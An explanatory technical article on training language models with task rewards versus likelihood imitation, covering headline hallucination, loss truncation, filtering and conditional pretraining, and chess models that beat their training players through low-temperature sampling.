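# Training language models with task rewards instead of likelihood imitation alone

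## Two ways to train a text generator: copying examples and earning rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train almost every such model by imitation. They collect human-written text and adjust the model to make that text as probable as possible. Many then add reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates its own text, and a rule, a person or another program gives that text a score, called a reward. The developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring text more probable.

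The choice between the two matters most when the examples are flawed, as they usually are. Journalists sometimes write headlines that misstate the article, and chess players blunder. A model that imitates such text perfectly will reproduce the flaws as often as they occur. A model trained on a reward need not reproduce them, because its objective doesn't require it to match the examples, but it then depends on the reward being right. Whether it ends up better than its training data is hard to say, partly because people use "better than the data" to mean several different things.

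### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often 50,000 of them or more. Given the input and the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The program draws one token, appends it, and repeats the whole calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output y for an input x is therefore a product, a factorisation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, takes as the starting point:

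p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Whoever runs the model can also change how it samples tokens, usually by setting the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens more strongly, and near 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable one.

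In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given state. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

### The two objectives

Imitation needs a dataset of inputs paired with human-written outputs, or references: an article and its headline, say. The log loss on a reference is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average:

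minimise the average of −log p(y | x), over pairs (x, y) in the dataset

Because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum, every token of every reference contributes its own term to the loss. The loss also grows without limit as the probability of a reference approaches zero. A reference with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

Reward training replaces the log loss with a score r(x, y):

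maximise the average of r(x, y), over inputs x and outputs y that the model itself generates

The important difference is that people wrote y in the first objective, while the model generates it in the second, which needs no reference except perhaps inside the scoring rule. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe this as a contrast between recall and precision. To get a low log loss, a model must put some probability on everything people wrote, good or bad. A high average reward requires the model's own outputs to be good, but the model can ignore other good outputs.

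### When 30% of the references are wrong

Suppose an input has two possible answers, and 70% of its references give the right one and 30% the wrong one. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The average log loss is then −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is q.

| Probability on the right answer (q) | Average log loss | Average reward |
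|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.99 |

The log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q). Raising q further makes the model more accurate but increases its loss, because it gives too little probability to the wrong references. Sampled at temperature 1, the best possible imitator errs 30% of the time. More data or a larger network will not lower that rate, because both only bring q closer to 0.7. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state more generally in *Transcendence* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the distribution that minimises the loss is the average of the distributions of the people who produced the data.

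Lowering the temperature helps here only because most of the references are right. The imitator gives the right answer 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1, and every time at 0, where it always picks its likelier answer. If 70% of the references were wrong instead, it would err 70% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

The reward optimum is q = 1 in both cases. Reversing the shares of right and wrong references does not change it, because the formula does not include them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also gives the general result that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output.

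They regard this collapse onto a single output as a defect, and for many uses of language they have a point. A model that returns the same top-scoring story every time someone asks for one is bad at telling stories, even if the reward was flawless. A common remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the model's original distribution, which comes up again with summarisation. For a question with one right answer, the collapse is harmless if the reward identifies that answer, but a reward that favoured a wrong one would drive q to 0 just as firmly.

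Imitation goes wrong in the 70/30 example because it copies text without any signal about which text is wrong, not because it uses a logarithm. If every reference were right, the likelihood optimum would also be q = 1, the same as the reward optimum. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the objectives in this setting, where "likelihood" means the probability of a correct answer. Ordinary RL maximises the average of that probability, while maximum likelihood maximises the average of its logarithm, which weights each input by one over the current success rate. An input that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts a hundred times as much as it would under plain reward, so imitation has some advantages on clean data.

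### Whose text the model learns from

Training is on-policy if the model learns from text it has just generated, and off-policy if the text has any other origin, such as a human dataset or another model. (Usage is a little loose. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training also call text on-policy when it comes from a slightly earlier version of the same model.)

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the trade-off. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy RL is like playing one's own games without a coach. The positions are relevant to the player, but the only feedback is the result.

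When a model learns by copying examples, its errors can compound. During maximum-likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token after a prefix that a person wrote. In use, it continues a prefix that it wrote itself. One bad token can lead it into a kind of text that the dataset does not contain, where its predictions are less reliable and further errors are more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. On-policy training addresses it directly by scoring the model on the texts it produces, including their mistakes.

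Imitation is off-policy and most RL on language models is on-policy, but reward training can also be off-policy. Pang and He maximise a reward using only the references, with no new samples. They weight each reference token by its probability under the current model, so that the fixed dataset approximates the model's own output. They argue that sampling might produce good text unlike any reference, but that no available reward function was reliable enough to recognise it. That worry was reasonable for summaries and translations in 2020, but it applies much less to a mathematics problem with a known answer.

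### One grade at the end

In most text tasks, the model receives a reward only once, when the output is complete. No one can judge whether half a proof is correct or half a headline is accurate, so every token before the last earns zero. Researchers call this a sparse reward, and it causes two difficulties.

One difficulty with reward training is getting started. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) points out that an untrained model produces only gibberish, all of which scores zero, so the scores provide no information about what to change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random sampling produces a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Reward training therefore nearly always begins with a model already trained by maximum likelihood, which succeeds often enough to provide outputs worth reinforcing.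 The drawback is that the starting model's existing behavior determines which outputs get sampled, and therefore which ones can earn rewards.

The other difficulty is working out which tokens deserve the credit. Thinking Machines give the example of a model that wrongly answers an arithmetic question with 21. The reward of zero makes the whole attempt less likely in future, but it does not show whether the model took the operations in the wrong order or miscalculated. Similarly, a correct answer reinforces any unnecessary steps that came before it. The useful steps can be separated from the rest only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the outputs that score well.

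Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of human text gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later on. A right-or-wrong grade gives at most one bit for the entire attempt, and attempts at reasoning problems ran to 10,000 tokens or more. At 3 bits per token, human text provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the grade. A grade carries a full bit only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average grade carries 0.08 bits, because failure was already nearly certain.

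These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measures of what it does learn, and some bits are much more valuable than others. The exact wording of a hasty message board comment takes many bits to specify and is worth almost nothing, while one bit indicating that a solution works bears directly on what the developer wants. Still, the figures make it surprising that RL succeeds on attempts that can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this success as a puzzle.

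### Four meanings of "exceeding the training data"

The weakest claim is that a model is better than the average reference. We can test this by scoring both the references and the model's outputs with the task reward and comparing the means. In the 70/30 example, the references average 0.7, and the perfect imitator at temperature 1 matches that exactly. How impressive it is to beat the references' average depends on their quality. If half of them are wrong, a model that is right 51% of the time does so.

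Being better than the best contributor is harder. If two people wrote equal shares of those references, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, a model that is right 80% of the time beats their 70% average but is still worse than the better writer. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as earning a higher average reward than every individual who supplied the data. They also prove that a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 cannot achieve this when the contributors answer the same inputs in equal numbers, because its average reward equals the contributors' average, which is never higher than the best contributor's.

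Work on mathematics and code mostly compares the model with the starting model instead. A model "improves" if it is right more often on the first attempt than it was before reward training. This doesn't directly show how the model compares with the data. A starting model that imitates badly might be right 20% of the time, reach 50% through RL, and still be well below references that are right 70% of the time.

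A rise in first-attempt accuracy can also mean either that a model solves the same problems more often or that it solves problems it never could before. If accuracy on ten problems rises from 30% to 60%, the model may have gone from solving each problem three times in ten to solving each six times in ten. Or it may have gone from solving three of the problems every time and the rest never to solving six every time. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, call the first kind of gain efficiency improvement and the second capability expansion.

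To tell them apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But p is unknown, and substituting an estimate for it makes pass@k too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the usual correction, which is to draw n outputs, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k outputs picked from the n without replacement include a correct one.

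The ranking of two models can flip as the number of attempts, k, grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) includes an invented example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 per attempt, the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 53% on average and the second 13%. By the formula, the second model overtakes the first at eleven attempts (the paper's figure is roughly twenty), and at a hundred it solves 99.8% on average, compared with 70% for the first.

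The strongest claim is that a model can solve problems that its starting model fails to solve in many attempts. Zhai and colleagues define this with an unlimited number of attempts, a simple definition that cannot be taken literally. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so unless sampling discards unlikely tokens, any answer that fits in the permitted length will eventually appear. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. To be usable, the claim needs a specific limit, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts.

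*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that zero successes in 128 attempts shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model's success rate is below about 2.3%. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five independent steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it will most likely fail all 128 attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues call that a new capability. One could equally say that the model could already do each step and has become more reliable, and the arithmetic does not settle which description is right.

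The 70/30 example is easier to classify. Suppose the perfect imitator is trained with a correct reward until it always gives the right answer. Its first-attempt accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and it now beats the average reference and both of the writers above. By the strongest of the four tests, though, the reward has added nothing, because the imitator already found the right answer within five attempts 99.8% of the time. Even if it had been right on only 30% of attempts, it would have found the answer within ten attempts 97% of the time.

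## News headlines with invented facts: why likelihood training copies errors

The last section's example assumed that 30% of references were wrong, and the share is similar in Gigaword, a large collection of news articles used to train headline-writing models. Each input is an article's opening sentence, and the reference is the headline that the newspaper or agency gave the article. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 of these headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts that were not in the input. In one example, the input is about Microsoft unveiling its first new operating system for personal computers in five years, and the headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday.

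When a news headline names a day of the week, the day is probably right, since the writer knew what day it was. But the model cannot work out the day from the input. To give such headlines a reasonable probability, it has to spread some probability over the days of the week, so when it writes its own headlines it will name a day and usually get it wrong. A model can therefore learn to write inaccurate headlines even if the ones it was trained on are accurate.

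Kang and Hashimoto also measured how well an ordinary language model predicted the 300 headlines. The average log loss was 34.3 for headlines that needed new facts and 20.5 for the rest. In natural logarithms, this gap of 13.8 means that the model gave a typical headline that needed new facts about a millionth of the probability it gave a typical headline that didn't. Some of the gap may be due to length, because the loss adds up over tokens. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% needed new facts.

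### Why the model cannot ignore them

One might hope that a model would write off these headlines as noise, but log loss makes that very expensive. The reason is its link to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p_ref for the distribution of human references and p for the model. Then

KL(p_ref, p) = average of [log p_ref(y | x) − log p(y | x)], over references y

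The average of −log p(y | x) is the log loss. The other term in the KL divergence depends only on the references, so training cannot change it, and lowering the log loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is zero only when the model matches the references exactly, including their invented facts. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to even one headline that people write, however good the model is elsewhere.

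Kang and Hashimoto compare this with total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible judge can tell the model's headlines from human ones. The judge sees a headline that is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and guesses which. The distance is 1 minus twice the judge's error rate. It is 0 if the judge can do no better than a coin toss and 1 if the judge is always right, so no single reference headline can raise it without limit.

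Suppose that a model is perfect except for the total probability it gives to headlines with new facts, which are 35% of the references:

| Probability on headlines with new facts | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 4.19 | 0.35 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.35 |

Both measures are zero when the model copies the data exactly, so total variation does not favour accurate headlines either. It only reduces the penalty for ignoring inaccurate ones from infinity to 0.35.

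The difference between log loss and total variation matters most when the model cannot fit all the data. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with a main cluster at zero and some invalid points well to the right. Minimizing log loss stretches the curve to cover both groups and puts its peak at about 3, where there is hardly any data. Picking the model's most probable output doesn't help, because that output is a bad one. Under total variation, the best curve stays near the main cluster.

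Total variation is hard to minimise directly. The obvious method is to use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained against a second network that evaluates its output. Kang and Hashimoto tested one on headlines. It scored 0.003 on a scale where higher scores mean that the output is harder to tell from human writing, compared with 0.55 for ordinary log-loss training.

### Dropping the headlines with the highest loss

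Log loss does provide some control over total variation (TV below), through a result called Pinsker's inequality:

TV(p, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_ref, p)

A low KL divergence therefore guarantees that the model is hard to tell from the references. If the divergence is infinite, the inequality guarantees nothing. Kang and Hashimoto's solution is to remove some fraction c of the references and train on what remains, whose distribution they call p_t. Removing a fraction c moves the distribution by at most c in total variation. The distance from the model to all the references is then at most its distance to p_t plus c. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the distance to p_t and squaring gives

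TV(p, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t, p) + 2c + c²

If a model reproduces 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% no probability, its total variation distance from the references is 0.1. Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on this distance, while the new bound, with c = 0.1, limits it to 0.46, which is still loose. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once c passes about 0.41, and Kang and Hashimoto report using c = 0.6 for headlines. The theory explains why dropping references is sensible, but it guarantees very little about their experiment.

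The bound also holds whichever references one removes, so it gives no help in finding the bad ones. For that, Kang and Hashimoto rely on the high losses they had seen in the 300 headlines. Their method, loss truncation, works as follows:

1. Train on all the data with ordinary log loss, for 100,000 updates. Losses mean little at the start of training, so dropping examples straight away would discard good ones. The model can also learn fluent English from headlines whose facts are useless to it.
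2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff above which the highest fraction c of them lie. Recompute it every 10,000 examples.
3. Train for another 100,000 updates, setting the loss to zero for every example above the cutoff so that it has no effect on the model.

They then filter the output using what they call rejection sampling. The model generates a batch of candidate headlines, and the program picks one at random from the 10% to which the model assigns the highest probability.

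Crowd workers rated the factual accuracy of headlines for 312 articles by how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The human headlines averaged 3.63. The model trained on plain log loss averaged 2.96 when sampled directly and 3.51 with beam search, which searches for a highly probable complete output. Loss truncation with rejection sampling averaged 3.79.

On this measure the model narrowly beat its average reference. The gap of 0.16 is about twice its standard error, and Kang and Hashimoto say only that the model matches the human level. It is also unclear how much truncation contributed, because they give no accuracy score for truncation alone or for rejection sampling from the ordinary model. In a separate test of general quality, truncation alone raised the score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered diversity only from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding rejection sampling raised quality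 to 0.92, but diversity fell to 0.12. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from choosing safe headlines, as low-temperature sampling also does. The chess experiments in the next section test low-temperature sampling on its own.

### Popular errors and old bugs

Loss truncation drops high-loss examples on the assumption that bad references are hard to predict. That is reasonable when a headline includes a weekday the article doesn't mention, but many errors are common. A model that has been trained on thousands of copies of a popular misconception predicts it easily, so dropping high-loss text would be more likely to remove the correction than the misconception.

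Lin, Hilton and Evans built the question set TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for this kind of error. Its questions cover matters on which many people hold false beliefs. They call the resulting wrong answers "imitative falsehoods", because the model produces them by imitating people well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that training after the imitation stage reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

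Models learn programmers' mistakes in the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reported that a model given poor code to continue tends to write more poor code, even if the user wants good code. We should expect this from imitation, since files that begin with poor code usually contain more of it.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for copies of specific bugs. They gave seven models the code preceding each faulty line in 546 past bugs from open-source Java projects, then compared the line each model wrote next with the faulty and corrected versions. On average, each model wrote 151 completions closer to the correction and 149 closer to the bug. GPT-4o reproduced the exact correction 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. Exact copies made up 83% of its buggy completions, compared with 15% for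 Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google.

A line that matches a known bug does not prove that the model memorised it, since a model might make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on bugs from 2021 to 2023 that were less likely to be in the training data, and exact copies fell from 28% of its completions to 6%. This suggests that many of the original copies were memorised. However, 30% of its completions were still closer to the bug than to the correction, compared with 34% before. The model seems to have replaced memorised bugs with other, similar-looking lines. Guo and colleagues compared only the text and did not run the code, so some of those lines may have been harmless.

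Changing the temperature or taking a vote among several completions made little difference to the balance between correct and buggy lines. This is because both remedies amplify the majority answer, as in the 70/30 example, and here there was hardly a majority. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, was also close to even, with 192 completions nearer the correction and 178 nearer the bug. It dates from January 2025 and was the newest model in the study, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

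### Errors that clean data would not prevent

Removing every false statement from the training data would stop a model from copying errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits such data well should still generate falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items in a sample that appear only once. So about 20% of the time, a question about a birthday will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model has learned that people answer such questions with a date, so it gives one, and with 365 to choose from it is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model trained only by imitation should get at least 20% of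 birthdays wrong.

The general argument uses the generator as a classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier is tested on a mixture of true statements and random false ones, the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones therefore cannot reliably generate correct birthdays.

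A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then fit the data badly, because people do state birthdays. One of the correction terms measures calibration, as the gap between the model's probabilities and how often things occur, and Kalai and colleagues show that minimising log loss pushes this term towards zero. A model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They add that there is no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, or about systematic matters like arithmetic.

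Copied errors and guesses need different treatment. Copied errors are in the training data, so a model that imitates the data better will repeat them more faithfully. Guesses fill gaps in the data, and repeating the true fact there a few more times fixes them. The headline that mentions Thursday leads to a mixture of the two, because the model copies the habit of naming a day and then guesses which one.

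Reward training does not automatically stop the guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model raises its expected score by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

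### Changing the loss, the data or the labels

Copied errors are easier to deal with, and several remedies still train on a fixed set of human text. One is to replace the logarithm. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) studies training objectives that use other functions of the probability a model gives to each reference token. The simplest choice is to maximise the average probability itself. In the 70/30 example, that average is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the model drops the minority answer altogether, even if the minority answer is the right one. GOLD, the off-policy method of Pang and He, relies on the model's existing preferences in a similar way and is discussed again under machine translation.

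To do better than the majority, the developer needs an outside judgement of which text is good. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared ways of using such judgements from the start of training. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each, and had a program score every sentence or line for one of three faults: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or breaches of the Python style guide.

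Filtering discards documents whose average score is too low. Weighting keeps everything but multiplies each segment's log loss by exp(R/β), where R is its score and β controls how much the score matters. Conditional training also keeps everything, but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and the user then prompts it with the "good" marker.

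The labels avoid the KL problem because the model can attach the bad text to the bad label while still matching all of the data. With perfect labels in the 70/30 example, the best imitator gives the right answer every time after a "good" marker. If the labels are right 90% of the time, 95% of the answers marked good are right, because 63% of all the references are right and marked good while 3% are wrong and marked good. Filtering with the same labels gives the same 95% but discards a third of the data.

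In the experiments, conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was also effective against all three faults, and was the best method for Python style. But for personal information and Python style, models trained with filtering made predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model, which Korbak and colleagues interpreted as a loss of general ability. Filtering did better on a test of working code, where it was the only method to match ordinary training when models were allowed 100 attempts. Weighting reduced the faults only slightly.

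Starting conditional training early also helped. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with it only in the last tenth. It seems easier to keep a model from learning a behavior than to remove it later, at least for models this small. None of the methods made the models safe against hostile prompts, which still drew out more bad text after ten rounds of attack.

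A program can spot all of these faults in a sentence or line without knowing whether the text is true. Invented facts are harder to detect because the scorer has to compare the headline with the article, and its mistakes pass into the data. The filtered baseline in the entailment experiment, described later, has this problem.

### What imitating filtered data can and cannot achieve

Filtering looks like data cleaning, but it is closely related to RL. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating the examples that pass a filter maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. (The underlying inequality is older, as they acknowledge, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the same proof in a few lines.)

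Let s be the distribution that produced the data, p the model and r the reward, which is 1 for examples that pass and 0 for the rest. The model's average reward can be rewritten as an average over the data, provided that s covers everything the model might produce:

average reward = average of [p(y)/s(y)] × r(y), over outputs y from s

Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u. Putting u = p(y)/s(y) gives

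average reward ≥ constant + average of r(y) log p(y), over outputs y from s

Since r is 0 for rejected examples, the last term is the log-likelihood of the accepted examples multiplied by the share of examples accepted. Making the accepted examples more probable therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward.

In the 70/30 example, the average reward is q and the floor is 0.7 × (1 + log(q/0.7)). They are equal at q = 0.7, where the model matches the data, and the gap between them widens as q moves away from 0.7. At q = 1, the reward is 1 and the floor is 0.95. Both are highest there, so filtering can achieve everything RL could in this example.

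Imitating only the successes falls short of RL when a bad method sometimes works. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a two-armed machine. The right arm always gives a reward of 1, while the left arm gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In text, the left arm might be a careless way of solving a problem that reaches the correct answer half the time. If the data come from pulling the arms at random, filtering out the failures discards the evidence against the left arm and leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model that imitates the remaining data pulls the right arm two-thirds of the time and averages a reward of 5/6. RL would learn to pull the right arm every time and average 1.

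Repeating the process, with the new model pulling the arms itself and the developer filtering again, raises the right arm's share of the successes to 4/5 and then 8/9, and the average reward from 5/6 to 9/10 and then 17/18. But this is now on-policy training, and someone has to grade every new attempt. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, a 2025 paper on RL for language models, makes the general point that training on good examples alone keeps a model close to the source of those examples, which limits its progress until it produces new examples.

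Qin and Springenberg avoid the new samples by giving an accepted example more weight as the model becomes more likely to produce it. On the two-armed machine, this leads the model to choose the right arm every time. They also used the method to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. The model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary imitation of the same solutions, a difference of three questions out of 30. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%.

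Reweighting can only favour some outputs already in the dataset over others. If every headline for an article contains an invented fact, no weighting of them will add an accurate one. The model might still write an accurate headline by generalising from other articles, but a filter applied to the old headlines would not check it.

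## Chess learned from weak players: when imitation beats its sources

The remedies in the last section all change the training data or the training objective. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models by plain imitation and only lowered the sampling temperature afterwards. Two of the three then played much better than any of the people whose games they had learned from. This is the main counterexample to the idea that an imitator can be no better than its data.

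### Learning chess from move lists

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website, which recorded about a billion of them between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 50 million parameters each, on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. A player rated 500 above an opponent should take about 95% of the points in their games.

The models trained on games that were each written as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The text included the moves and the result but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three reduced strengths that they had rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142.

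### Why temperature 1 is not enough

If several players face the same positions equally often, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 only matches their average, as noted earlier, so it cannot beat the best of them. The proof takes one line. The imitator averages the move probabilities of the k players, f₁ to f_k, and the expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by those probabilities, so the rewards average too:

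reward of the imitator = [reward of f₁ + … + reward of f_k] / k ≤ reward of the best player

Suppose that three players face a position with one good move and three tempting blunders, and each player has a different favourite blunder:

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
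| Imitator at temperature 1 | 40% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

The imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, less often than player 1. But the good move is the imitator's most common move, even though each player's most common move is a blunder.

### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature makes the imitator choose moves more as if the players were voting on them. Each player divides one vote among the moves according to how often they would play them, and at temperature 0 the imitator always plays the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move may have less than half the votes.

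The proof is short. At temperature T, a move with probability p has (p/p_max)^(1/T) times the weight of the most popular move, whose probability is p_max. If p is below p_max, this ratio shrinks to zero as T does. The imitator's reward therefore approaches the reward for always playing the winner. If that reward is higher than the best player's by any margin, the imitator also beats the best player at every sufficiently low temperature. (Zhang and colleagues apply the softmax to probabilities rather than logits, but the limit is the same.)

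The vote only helps if the players' mistakes differ. The next table gives the imitator's chance of playing the good move in the example above, and its chance if all three players preferred blunder A instead:

| Temperature | Different blunders | Same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The right move can win a vote even if very few players know it, as long as the others guess at random. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists who each play perfectly in their own kind of position and randomly elsewhere. With 100 specialists and 30 legal moves, one specialist knows the right move and 99 guess, so the right move gets 4.3% of the vote and every other move gets 3.3%. A model trained on limited data might not detect such a small lead.

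### The ratings

At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the 1000 model may have been nearer 1450, which Zhang and colleagues also report. The model capped at 1500 did not rise above its cap.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 model played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish. In each position, they also sampled 100 moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. That chance averaged 37.8% for the temperature-1 moves and 39.95% for the moves the model played. The played moves matched Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, compared with 23% for the temperature-1 moves. The improvement varied by position and exceeded 5 percentage points in some. We would expect this if weak players usually make reasonable moves but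 lose games through occasional blunders that few others would make.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one, whereas a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The moves varied less as the rating cap rose, as their explanation predicts.

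This evidence is suggestive at best. There are only three caps, and most positions after move 16 occur only once, so the measurement misses much of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. Varied moves also don't guarantee that the best move is the most popular. None of the models got much beyond 1500, so perhaps that is about the limit for a model of this size playing blindfold. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

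### Mistakes that many players make

Other chess models also play better than the players they imitate. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks that each imitate players at one level, from 1100 to 1900, and report that all nine play above the level they imitate. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their idiosyncratic mistakes. Lichess has listed that version as rated 1582 in classical chess, the site's slow format.

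But Maia still makes many human blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those cases it rates the blunder as the most likely move. A lower temperature would likewise make the popular misconceptions in the last section more frequent. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

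### Imitators that combine what different people know

An imitator can also beat its sources in ways that don't depend on a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them using invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs containing the facts they believed, and a language model learned to imitate those paragraphs.

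The results of their voting experiment matched the chess theory's prediction. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but about 20% at temperature 1.

A model can also outperform its sources because people write more about subjects they know. The proof that temperature 1 is not enough assumed that everyone contributes equally to every subject, which is rarely true of real text. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 beats both without any vote, scoring 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%.

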